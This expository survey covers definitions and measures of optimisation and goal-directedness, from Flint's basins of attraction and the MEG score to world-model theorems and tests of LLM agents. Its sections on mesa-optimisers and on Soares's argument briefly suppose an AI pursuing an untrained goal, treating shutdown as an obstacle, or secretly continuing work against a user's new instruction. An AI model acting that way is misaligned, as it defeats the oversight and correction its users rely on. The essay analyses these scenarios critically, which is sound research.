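The comparison can also miss real optimisers. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan adapts philosophers' thought experiments about whether people are responsible for acts they could not have avoided. Suppose a second robot waits in a cupboard and will tidy the room if the first one doesn't. The first robot does all the work, but the room would have been tidy without it, so it scores 0 bits.

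Filan wanted a better definition, one that people could check by reading the program. A programmer might train a neural network without realising that it has learned to do optimisation of its own, perhaps towards a slightly different goal. If that optimiser is dangerous, people want to avoid running it to see what it does. Others have experimented on systems without looking inside them.

### Disturbing the system

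Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from any of a broad range of starting configurations (its "basin of attraction") into a much smaller set of target configurations, even if something disturbs it on the way.

One of his examples is a short program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with a guess of 1 and repeatedly nudges the guess down the slope of (x² − 2)², which is lowest where x² is 2. If you overwrite the guess while the program is running, it continues from the new number and still arrives at 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer. A team of builders would similarly rebuild a wall you knocked down overnight, but a satellite pushed into a different orbit stays there.

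Every basin has an edge. Flint says that the first guess can be any number, but the program he prints goes to −1.414 if the first guess is −1, and its guesses grow without limit if the first guess is 100. An observer could find the edges of this basin by trying many numbers or by reading the code.

The bottle cap fails Flint's test. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin, and if you move a molecule outside, it has no tendency to come back. Flint rejects the question about the liver. A person trying to make money and the surrounding economy together form an optimising system, but Flint thinks that asking whether the liver does the optimising is like asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting.

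That answer is less helpful if you want to measure intelligence. To divide optimisation power by resources, you have to know whose resources to count, and so which part of the system is the agent.

Under Flint's definition, the observer doesn't have to infer preferences, because the target is wherever the system reliably ends up. But this means a system can't reliably miss its target. The patient whose hand swings until he spills his glass of water would count as part of a system whose target is spilled water.

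The definition also covers a ball in a valley, which rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes. Flint accepts this and treats optimisation as a matter of degree. If you add a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the ball will get there even if you put a barrier in its way. You can also make the robot carry the ball uphill with a tiny change to its memory, whereas no comparably small change will make gravity do so. He calls this retargetability. To test for it, you usually have to open the robot and know which part of its memory to change.

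A tree also counts. It grows towards its full size after losing a branch, or even its trunk, though no single part of it does the optimising. The wiki page *Defining optimization* similarly counts simple attractors as optimisers and calls the more interesting ones agents.

A reviewer of Flint's essay thought its definition of optimising systems was far too broad, since it would include pandemics and runaway global warming. The reviewer thought it left out learning, which lets an agent steer towards its goal in many different worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in. Flint distinguishes goal-directed agents from the wider class of optimising systems, but doesn't define such agents.

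### Changing what actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a stricter test in *Discovering Agents*, under which an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it won't grow if somebody widens the pipe. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit will change the price when it learns that its customers have become more careful with money.

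Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle square of a row of three. The mouse tries to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it intends only 75 per cent of the time and slips the other way the rest. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time and otherwise on the left. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70 per cent.

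An experimenter can change the ice or where the cheese tends to be:

| Goes the way it intended | Cheese on the right | Chance of cheese if it tries right | Chance if it tries left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | 30% |

A mouse that wants cheese should try right in the first and last rows and left in the other two. A clockwork mouse that always goes right would do equally well in the first row, but it would still go right in the second and third.

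Two further experiments distinguish what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it. The first makes the mouse's chance of getting cheese the same wherever it ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. The second sends the mouse left or right at random, whatever it tries to do. If the mouse then stops responding to where the cheese is, it had previously changed direction for the sake of the consequences.

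The mouse must be able to find out about each change. Kenton and colleagues imagine putting it in the same conditions repeatedly until its habits settle, then changing the conditions and letting its habits settle again. If the experimenter changed the ice for only one run, the mouse would have no chance to adapt, so its failure to adapt would not be evidence about whether it is an agent.

The test is still behavioural in one sense, because it doesn't require looking inside the mouse's head. The change of policy that Kenton and colleagues describe is a change in the mouse's settled habits. If "policy" means the complete rule for responding to every possible series of trials, the mouse has one policy throughout and the experiments sample it. A lookup table that listed the mouse's move after every possible series would also pass the test. Like Ryle's account of intelligence, the test depends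 on dispositions, which a recording of the mouse in its usual surroundings may not reveal.

But the observer has to assume something about the mouse's mind, as in the umbrella problem from Geach and Chisholm. A mouse that doesn't adapt may have no goal, may not have noticed the change, or may not like cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals, but they assume that agents always maximise expected utility and always break ties the same way.

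Whether something counts as an agent also depends on where the observer draws the system's boundary. If somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, and Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. Similarly, for most programs that learn by trial and error and then stop learning, they count the training process as an agent but generally not the finished program.

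The result also depends on which variables the observer includes. If the observer measures the mouse's position but leaves out the cheese, the procedure will label the position as the goal. If a person and a robot work toward the same goal, the procedure will merge them into one agent.

Even so, the test handles the liver well, because livers would go on cleaning blood even if clean blood somehow made people poorer. One advantage over the agents-and-devices calculation is that the test can handle a system with only two options. In that calculation, a goal can hardly shorten the description of the mouse's behaviour, because whether it goes left or right already takes only one bit to describe.

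### Scoring the mouse

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no verdict with a score. They start from Dennett's intentional stance. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is

MEG(π) = max over π′ of E [ Σ ( log π′(D | what the system observes) − log (1 ÷ n) ) ], where the sum is over every decision D.

The symbols have the following meanings:

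- π is the system's actual policy, and E is the average over what happens when the system follows it.
- π′ is a model of a system pursuing the goal. There is one or more for each average utility that a policy could achieve, and each is as random as it can be while achieving that average.
- n is the number of options in the decision D.

Entropy measures randomness. Using the most random policy at each level of success assumes nothing about the system except how successful it is. The formula takes the score of the model that best predicts the real system and subtracts the score of a prediction that treats every option as equally likely.

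In the running example, a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or right, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best model of a cheese-seeker also goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Using natural logarithms, its average score is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or −0.50. The guesser scores log ½, or −0.69. The difference is 0.19, or about 0.28 bits. A mouse that always went to the cheese would get the maximum difference of 0.69, or one bit.

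This resembles Yudkowsky's measure, and the two agree for the perfect mouse, because getting the cheese has a baseline probability of ½. They differ for a mouse that moves at random. It gets the cheese half the time, so it averages half a bit of optimisation power, but its goal-directedness is zero.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score doesn't depend on the scale or zero point of the utilities and is never below zero. They also prove that a system gets the maximum score if it always takes the uniquely best option, and zero if it can't affect the thing it supposedly wants. A bottle cap also scores zero, because it has only one option.

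A system also reaches the maximum score if it always takes the single worst option. A mouse that runs away from the cheese 80 per cent of the time gets the same 0.19 as one that runs towards it equally often. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that one could make the score negative when a policy does worse than chance. That would label the mouse that runs away as avoiding cheese, though Armstrong and Mindermann's perverse planner would behave the same way while wanting the cheese.

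An observer who doesn't know the goal computes the measure for many candidate goals and keeps the one with the highest score. Another theorem shows that when everything a system does to a distant target passes through something nearer, the system scores at least as highly for the nearer thing. If Filan's liver affects his bank balance only by keeping him healthy, it must score at least as highly for his health as for his balance. One of Filan's readers had informally suggested much the same thing, that the liver is better thought of as optimising health because its effect on his income is indirect.

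In one experiment, the researchers used a grid with a goal in one corner, a cliff beside the direct route, and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards the cliff. They enlarged the goal from one square to four and calculated the best policy for each size. The score for the stated goal fell as the goal grew, because more policies would have reached it by chance. The score for an unknown goal stayed high, because the best policy headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked like that of an agent whose goal was only those squares.

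To calculate the score, an observer needs to know what the system can observe and do, and must be able to try other policies in the same environment. Otherwise the observer can't find out how much cheese a more random mouse would get. A film of the mouse is therefore not enough, though an explicit causal model isn't necessary. The observer doesn't have to open or disturb the mouse, because the experiments are on its surroundings.

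The score can change completely depending on which variables the observer counts as possible goals. Any deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, even that of the creature that just twitches, so the observer has to exclude actions from the possible goals. If she also excludes what the system is actually pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues accept this and describe the score as the evidence that a set of variables provides about a system's goals.

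The score also covers only the situations the system normally gets into. Two policies that differ only in their first step may get very different scores if that step takes them to different parts of a maze. MacDermott and colleagues think that interventions like Kenton's, or looking inside the system, might separate its real goals from ones that merely fit its behaviour.

### Opening the box

Suppose you train a program in mazes where every door is red and reward it for reaching a door. It may learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and in those mazes it would behave the same either way. The difference appears when you put it in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors.

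In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues define an optimiser by what happens inside it. A system is an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. They write that being an optimiser is "not a property of its input-output behavior". When training produces a network that is itself an optimiser, they call it a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below".

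Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the objective that a system's behaviour appears to serve from the one its search actually uses. Even a bottle cap has the first kind, even if that is just to behave exactly like a bottle cap, but it lacks the second because it doesn't search for anything. Its designer did the searching, by considering various objects that might keep water in a bottle.

On this definition, Deep Blue is an optimiser whether or not it is connected to a screen. Someone who found the objective in the maze program could also predict what it would do the first time it encountered a blue door.

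The five approaches give different answers about a thermostat:

| Test | What the observer does | Bottle cap | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better outcome than without the system | Compares outcomes with and without it | Passes | Passes |
| Flint | Disturbs the system | Fails | Passes, together with the room and heater |
| Kenton and colleagues | Changes what its actions do | Fails | Fails, unless its designers count as part of it |
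| MacDermott and colleagues | Watches it and tries other policies in its environment | Scores zero | Scores highly for keeping the temperature steady |
| Hubinger and colleagues | Looks for an internal search | Fails | Fails |

The last test can be hard to apply even with the program in front of you. Flint's program for the square root of 2 calculates the objective, (x² − 2)², but never uses the result. It updates its guess with a separate formula for the slope. If you delete the unused line, the guesses stay the same, but the objective no longer appears anywhere in the code. It would be odd if this stopped the program from being an optimiser. If we say that the slope formula represents the objective implicitly, it is hard to say what "explicitly" excludes. When Filan later reviewed his own post, he knew of no definition that would let people decide from a system's mechanism whether it was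 an optimiser.

A more serious objection is that much competent behaviour involves no such search. One of AlphaGo's networks picks a move without looking ahead, and plants, according to Hubinger and colleagues, merely carry out heuristics that evolution selected. Natural selection itself is a difficult case. Hubinger and colleagues treat it as an optimiser whose objective is reproductive success, but only as an analogy. Nothing in nature writes that objective down and consults it, so natural selection wouldn't meet their definition if read strictly.

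Some animals that seem to plan may not store an explicit goal either. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) interpret a study of mouse brain activity by El-Gaby and colleagues as showing that the mice track their progress through a familiar kind of task without needing to represent the goal itself.

Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent pursuit of an objective. They focus on it because a system that searches can produce behaviour that its training never selected. Evolution shaped humans to reproduce, for example, but humans also build computers and sometimes decide not to have children. This is a good reason to look for search when worrying about AI, but not to require it for intelligence, since a system that used some other method to reach the same results, just as efficiently and in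 just as many domains, would steer equally well.

### Is there anything to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that neither behavioural nor internal methods can measure goal-directedness objectively. On their view, a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples are less damaging than they suggest. In one, a mouse is in a grid with no cheese, where wandering about is as good a way to get cheese as any other. They say that behavioural definitions would make the mouse goal-directed towards cheese. But its score on MacDermott and colleagues' measure is zero, as Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge in a footnote. They reply that zero is also the highest score anyone could get there. This is true, but a measure of evidence should give zero in that case, because a grid without cheese provides no evidence about who wants cheese. Adding cheese to the grid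 would make it possible to test whether the mouse wants it.

The same answer applies to their mouse that falls into a black hole whichever way it goes. Its choices don't affect the outcome, so we can't tell from them whether it wanted that outcome.

Rajcic and Søgaard also put two mice in the grid, each deciding what to do partly by guessing what the other will do. The calculation quickly becomes too large to carry out. This is a serious practical limit, but a quantity can be objective and still too hard to compute. They acknowledge that failing to measure something isn't evidence that it is absent.

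Their strongest argument concerns how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow, or an end to its hunger. It may want the cheese now or be content to wait. Experiments can separate some of these. If you dye the cheese blue and put a yellow block beside it, you will learn whether colour mattered. But the possible distinctions are endless, and the mouse may have no settled disposition about many of them, so there may be no fact about whether it wants cheese in general or only cheese of this kind.

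They argue that looking inside a system doesn't automatically help, because different systems can pursue the same goal through very different mechanisms. To support this, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then trained other programs to tell from a network's raw weights (the numbers that training adjusts) which task it had learned, and these programs did no better than chance.

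The experiment is weak evidence about goals. A network that sorts points into two groups doesn't search for anything, so Hubinger and colleagues would say that it has a task but no objective of its own. The weights also determine everything the network does, so if networks trained on the two tasks classify any points differently, the difference must be in the weights, and one could find it by running the networks. The failure shows that two kinds of program couldn't extract the information from raw weights, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the choice of program may explain this. The experiment also doesn't directly test the method they criticise, Xu and Rivera's, which examines the activity inside a network instead of its weights.

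Their last argument about internal methods is that a goal may depend partly on the outside world. An astronaut on her way to the Evening Star is on her way to Venus, whether or not she knows that they are the same planet. You couldn't tell where she will land by inspecting her brain alone. This is right, but it doesn't make her destination a matter of opinion. It means that you have to look at the astronaut and the sky together.

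Rajcic and Søgaard are therefore right that every score depends on the observer's choice of variables, as MacDermott and colleagues had also said. But a measurement can depend on such a choice without being subjective. A passenger's speed is zero relative to her train and 100 miles an hour relative to the track, and both figures are correct. Two observers who agree on the goal, the options and the environment will both get 0.19 for the mouse. They can still disagree about which goals are worth testing, because the formula doesn't determine that.

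Rajcic and Søgaard instead recommend putting systems in realistic simulations and watching how they behave over time, without trying to define their goals. They suggest looking for features such as persistence. But the builders at Flint's house persist in putting up walls while constantly changing their methods, so an observer must decide what they are persisting at before recording their persistence.

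## What successful steering shows about internal models and wants

Flint's builders keep putting up walls whatever anyone does to stop them. Nate Soares would probably say that they want a wall "in the behaviorist sense", a phrase he used in a 2023 essay for a system that causes a particular outcome from many different starting points and despite many different obstacles. He could say this without knowing anything about the builders' minds.

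His example, which he credits to Yudkowsky, is a blender. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples. But if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in, we might start talking about its goals, even if we had no idea how it worked inside. The definition is close to Tolman's account of purpose, except that Tolman also required the animal to get better at reaching its end.

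### Long tasks and wanting

Some people had noticed that language models don't seem to want very much, and asked when those who had expected otherwise would change their minds. Soares replied that the models of the time were also bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects or a series of novels with a lot of foreshadowing, and that the two observations were "more-or-less the same fact".

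Soares argues that a long task in the real world runs into surprises. To finish reliably, a system has to notice each problem, find a way round it and head for the old target again instead of drifting towards a new one, which is what he means by wanting. Chess programs fit this description, since they plan ahead fairly well and steer the game towards checkmate whatever their opponent does. He treats all this as a matter of degree, so he could accept that Flint's program wants the square root of 2 very slightly.

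Soares calls the point almost tautological, and it is hard to dispute as long as "wants" keeps this meaning. Problems arise when people draw further conclusions from the word. He himself concludes that such a system, if it has the wrong target, will treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

Two coding assistants could each work on a program for a week, through crashes and missing files, but respond differently to a new instruction from the user. One takes the instruction as a new starting point and immediately drops the program, while the other treats it as an obstacle and carries on in secret. They are equally good at the long task, and on Soares's definition both want to finish the program. You couldn't tell from a week of successful work which kind of assistant you had. So the argument gives reason to expect persistence within a task, but not in the face of new instructions,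 which would need a separate argument.

Soares's second claim is that the system's target may differ from the one its developers trained it for. Like Hubinger and colleagues, he points to human evolution. People wanted things such as good meals and admiring friends, which used to go along with having many descendants, and then they invented birth control. He says he gives even less argument for this claim than for the first. But if it is right, reliable success shows only that the system has some target that goes along with the observed one under the conditions so far. The maze program, for example, might have been seeking doors or red things.

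### Every good regulator

Soares makes no claim about what goes on inside a system that wants things in his sense. On a much older argument, a successful system must contain a model of whatever it controls. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby made this argument in a 1970 paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". According to *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, more than 1,700 later works cite the paper, although it is notoriously hard to read and people still argue about whether it shows what it claims.

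Suppose a greenhouse has a heater with several settings, and the temperature inside depends on the setting and the weather. Conant and Ashby define the best regulator as the one that makes the inside temperature as predictable as possible, which means minimising its entropy. If the heater sometimes produces 19°C and sometimes 21°C in the same weather, always choosing whichever temperature is more common overall would make the result more predictable. So the best regulator produces exactly one temperature in each kind of weather. If two settings produce the same temperature in the same weather, switching between them at random adds unnecessary complexity. The simplest of the best regulators therefore uses only one setting in each kind of weather, and Conant and Ashby call this a model of the weather.

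John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) argues that this result is much weaker than the original paper's title suggests. Any fixed rule from weather to settings counts as a "model", including one that simply copies its input. The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the state of the system perfectly, so it never has to infer that state. Finally, a predictable outcome can still be bad, since a heater that kills the plants by keeping them at 50°C every day also achieves an entropy of zero.

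Wentworth repairs the theorem in two steps. He first replaces entropy with expected utility and gives the regulator imperfect evidence, such as a barometer reading. The simplest of the best regulators then acts as if it had calculated the probability of each kind of weather from the reading and chosen a setting on that basis. But it may not have calculated anything, because a list that pairs barometer readings with heater settings would behave exactly the same way.

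The second step gives conditions under which the regulator must store a model. Suppose a scout studies a valley in the morning, when she may keep a note of what she saw, and learns in the afternoon where she has to go. Directions to the church are enough if she is always sent there, but if she could be sent anywhere, her note has to record everything about the valley that might affect her route. Wentworth's conditions are that the regulator makes the best possible decisions, gets information in at least two stages, keeps as little information as it can, and faces a sufficiently wide range of possible problems, depending on the later information. The range is wide enough if, for any two different sets of probabilities about the system, at least one problem has a different best solution under each. He proves that what the regulator keeps must then be equivalent to the probabilities that Bayes'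 rule would give it.

This is a much better theorem, but its third condition is about the inside of the regulator. A scout with a film camera could keep all the morning's footage and consult it in the afternoon. She would choose the same routes as the scout with the note, but she would have stored raw pictures and no conclusions about the valley. An observer who sees only the routes can't tell the two scouts apart, so he can't apply the theorem without finding out how much each of them stored.

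Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, instead keep the claim that every good regulator has a model, but weaken what having a model means. They prove that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently.

We can interpret the same thermostat as having different beliefs, and nothing in the thermostat determines which interpretation is right. Suppose the room warms by one degree a minute while the heating is on and cools by one degree a minute while it is off. After each minute, the thermostat checks the temperature and turns the heating on at 19°C or below and off at 20°C or above. If the system starts with the heating on at 18° or 19°, or off at 20° or 21°, it will stay within those four combinations for ever. So we can say the thermostat believes the room is at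 18° or 19° when the heating is on, and at 20° or 21° when it is off. But if the system starts with the heating on at 19° or off at 20°, it will stay within just those two combinations. We can then say the thermostat believes the room is at exactly 19° when the heating is on, and exactly 20° when it is off.

A doorstop has a model in this sense too. It has only one state, so its single belief, that everything is still in order, never changes. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change as she rules out suspects. They accept that the observer has to decide what counts as the agent, what it is trying to do and how it does it. This explains why engineers can build simple robots that work well with no apparent model. But it also means that saying that something has a model tells us little unless we also know how much its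 supposed beliefs depend on what happens.

### Recovering a model from a policy

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove something more demanding. They work at the AI company Google DeepMind, and by a world model they mean a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from each state of the environment to each other state. Their theorem applies when the following conditions hold:

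- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in.
- Some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other.
- The odds of what an action leads to depend only on the current state, and they never change.
- The agent has at least two actions to choose from and never chooses at random.
- The agent takes goals as instructions and is reasonably good at achieving them.

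A goal may have several steps that the agent must complete in order, and the number of steps is the goal's depth. A goal may also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. An agent is "reasonably good" if, for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time, a reasonably good agent must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time.

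Under these conditions, the policy alone determines an estimate of each transition's probability *P*, with an error of at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The estimate improves slowly as the agent handles longer goals and fails less often. Suppose *P* is 0.8 and δ is 0.1. If the agent can manage goals of depth 101, the estimate is within about 0.06 of the truth. To get within 0.006, the agent must manage a depth of about 10,000. An agent only a tenth as successful as the best possible one at goals of depth 901 must still have a policy that determines *P* to within 0.06. For a rare event with a *P* of 0.001, the first agent's error could be nearly 0.005, so it might behave as if the event never happened.

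### Asking the agent to bet

The proof works by giving the agent choices between two goals. For example, a robot could replace the mouse on the icy floor, where 75 per cent of attempts to go right succeed. The robot must try to go right 100 times, starting each time from the middle square. It has to commit to one of two goals, either reaching the right-hand square at most *r* times or reaching it more than *r* times.

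If *r* is 60, a good robot chooses "more than 60", which is almost certain to happen. If *r* is 90, it chooses "at most 90". As the observer raises *r* one step at a time, the best robot switches at 75. The observer can infer that an attempt to go right succeeds about three-quarters of the time, without seeing the floor. A less reliable robot may switch a little early or late, which is why the error grows with δ. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and result produces the whole model.

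The theorem avoids Geach and Chisholm's umbrella problem because the observer sets the goals and assumes that the agent pursues them well. A robot that pursued the opposite of every instruction would violate this assumption, so the theorem wouldn't apply to it. Richens and colleagues present their procedure as completing a set of three methods. Planning works out a policy from an environment and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning works out a goal from an environment and a policy, and their procedure works out the environment from a policy and its goals.

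The researchers tried a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from records of random behaviour, and those with longer records became competent at deeper goals. The training was repeated ten times with different records. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee about any of them. But the average error of the recovered model was low, and it was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the goal depth an agent could manage with an average shortfall of 4 per cent or less. This is encouraging, though an environment with 20 visible states is far simpler than a city or a company.

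Agents that care only about the next step are an exception. If the robot has to be in the right-hand square after one move, it only needs to know that trying right is at least as likely to work as trying left. That comparison doesn't limit either probability on its own. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind can have a policy from which nobody can recover anything about the probabilities. The theorem thus links internal models to long tasks, which Soares also linked to wanting.

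What success shows about an agent's internal model also depends on the kind of success. Richens and Tom Everitt had earlier shown that an agent which adapts to a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned what causes what. An agent that only has to achieve new goals in the same environment needs less causal knowledge. If the air in a greenhouse is damp whenever the windows are misty, a robot can plan around that fact without knowing which causes the other. If somebody started wiping the windows, the robot would need to know this to predict whether the air would stay damp.

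### In what sense does the agent contain the model?

The procedure's only input is the policy, so it produces the same model from any two systems with the same policy, even if one is a lookup table like Block's and the other is a robot that plans.

A road atlas often has a chart that gives the distance between every pair of towns. If these are straight-line distances, you can use them to draw a map of the towns, though it may come out rotated or mirrored. In that sense, the chart contains the map. But you can look up a distance without drawing a map, and there may be no map anywhere else in the book.

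Richens and colleagues say that learning such a policy is "informationally equivalent" to learning a world model. They say they have proved that the model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan, and they decline to say what the agent knows. So the theorem is about dispositions, although the paper's title refers to what agents contain. It shows that a sufficiently capable policy fits one environment and not others.

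The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no explicit representation of it. Some engineers took this as a reason to train agents without models, because accurate models are so hard to learn. But if the theorem is right, an agent that is good at long and varied goals must still learn the facts a model would contain, in some form. The theorem doesn't rule out Brooks's claim about explicit representations, because it doesn't require the agent to have any.

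A system's size is better evidence of what is inside it. An explicit model of the environment in the experiment needs at most 2,000 numbers (20 states × 5 actions × 20 possible results), plus a way to plan. A table that listed a response to every possible sequence of 50 states could need 20⁵⁰ entries, or about 10⁶⁵, for a single goal. If a system that fits on a laptop does well at thousands of such goals, it can't be using that table, and it is probably working out its actions from something much more compact. This inference is reasonable, but it depends on how much the system can store as well as on its success. The steering definition's efficiency condition also depends on how much the system can store.

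Later work has extended the theorem without changing this point. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) drops the requirement that the agent sees everything, and shows that less general agents also contain enough information for someone to compute a model. It also works from the actions an agent takes for different goals. The term "world model" is still used loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use it for programs that generate video, learned simulators and several other things.

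### The agent structure problem

The theorems so far concern models. An agent in the ordinary sense also has goals and a way of choosing actions to serve them, which raises the question of whether success requires those parts too. Scott Garrabrant asked in 2019 whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. Wentworth took up the question in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) and, according to *Agent structure problem*, offered a bounty for progress on it.

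Alex Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) came out of a research project he led at AI Safety Camp. Altair says a thing shows agent behaviour when it makes the world develop in a particular way rather than as it would have by default, and the more specific the target, the more agentic the behaviour. This is optimisation in Yudkowsky's sense, so it raises the same question of where the baseline comes from. Agent structure concerns the thing's parts, and Altair asks, among other things, what a planning module could look like and how it would relate to search.

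The conjecture is that a system which behaves like an agent probably has the structure of one. *Agent structure problem* calls it "pre-formal", because nobody has yet stated it precisely enough to prove or refute. The word "probably" is essential because Block's table is an exception. The probability depends on which systems we count. There may be no sensible way to say what most systems are like if we include every possible policy and every way of implementing it. The conjecture looks much more likely for systems of limited size that evolution or machine learning might plausibly produce, because a compact system can't hold a separate answer for every situation. Altair wants conditions that correspond to something in nature, and a limit on size would be a good candidate. A proof would still have to show that these compact systems have goals and planning, rather than some other compact arrangement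 such as AlphaGo's move-picking network or a plant's heuristics.

### Ability and effort

Failure is ambiguous as well. A system may miss a target because it can't hit it or because it isn't really trying. Soares's definition doesn't separate these cases, since a system that tries hard and fails doesn't reliably cause the outcome. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, do separate them. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

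(actual performance − random performance) ÷ (performance at full capability − random performance).

The language models move toy blocks in a simulated world by typing commands. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm tall. A model can measure a block any number of times, but each reading is off by a random amount, typically about a tenth of the block's height. In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks.

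Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks. Two blocks picked at random come to 15 cm on average, while the tallest two come to 17.5 cm. When measuring is its only task, the model measures accurately enough that its towers should average 17.4 cm, but they average 16.8 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (16.8 − 15) ÷ (17.4 − 15), or 0.75. A model that was bad at measuring but made full use of the ability it had would score 1.

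In a second task, the model is told the heights and must divide the blocks into two towers as close to equal in height as possible. A third adds building the towers, with a one-in-five chance that an action goes wrong and a one-in-five chance that an irrelevant Wikipedia passage interrupts the model. A fourth combines everything. The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, thirty times for each combination of task and number of blocks.

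Most of the models were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and built its towers anyway. Three of its five readings were over 10 cm, which is taller than any block could be.

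The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar in two other tests, which recorded how often a model rebuilt a tower that kept falling down and how many measurements it took when it could stop at any time, although some Gemini models ranked differently. Gemini 2.0 Flash did somewhat better when the researchers told it to "really go for it" and somewhat worse when they told it that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it fell well short of what it could do.

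This is evidence that behaviour can show a difference between a model's ability and its effort. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect when they only had to build a specified tower, but they did no better than other models when they also had to plan it. Everitt and colleagues found that the longer text of the larger tasks didn't explain the decline.

Interpreting the difference as "effort" requires assuming that a model tries its hardest on the small tasks and understands how they fit together in the large one. The score also covers only the goal in the instructions. A company may have trained its model to finish promptly and keep its answers short, and a model that stops measuring early may be consistently pursuing that goal. The test can't distinguish weak pursuit of the tower-building goal from pursuit of a different one, though it improves on tests that count every failure as a lack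 of purpose. All eight models are now out of date, so the method is of more lasting interest than the scores.

### Comparing a model's moves with its map

A third explanation of failure is that the system has the right goal but false beliefs. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to detect this by comparing a language model's behaviour with what they could read from its internal representations. They gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B text maps of square mazes, from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and asked it to reach a goal one move at a time.

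The model's behaviour looked fairly goal-directed. It made more mistakes in larger and more cluttered mazes, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

Keys also distracted it. When there was no door and the key was useless, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that it had learned from games to associate keys with progress. This is a small example of behaviour aimed at something nobody asked for, as in Soares's second claim, though a habit would explain it as well as a want would.

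The researchers recorded the model's activations, the numbers that pass through its network as it runs. They then trained a small second network, called a probe, to predict from these numbers what was in each square of the maze. The probe was right about 70 per cent of the time. It was poor at identifying walls, but it placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average. The researchers use Tolman's term "cognitive map" for this kind of representation, which shows where things are. It isn't a world model in Richens and colleagues' sense, because it doesn't predict the effects of actions.

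The researchers then worked out the best moves on the map they decoded. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map. They conclude that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate internal map rather than a lack of purpose. An observer who saw only the real maze and the moves couldn't have drawn this conclusion.

The figure is less impressive than it sounds because there are only four possible moves, and in an open maze two of them are often equally good. A move that is wrong in the real maze will therefore sometimes be right on an inaccurate map by luck. The real maze also explained the model's moves slightly better overall than the decoded map did. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to having reduced a blurred position to a single square. When they allowed several possible positions, the decoded map explained the moves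 better than the real maze, but allowing more positions also gives each move more ways to count as right.

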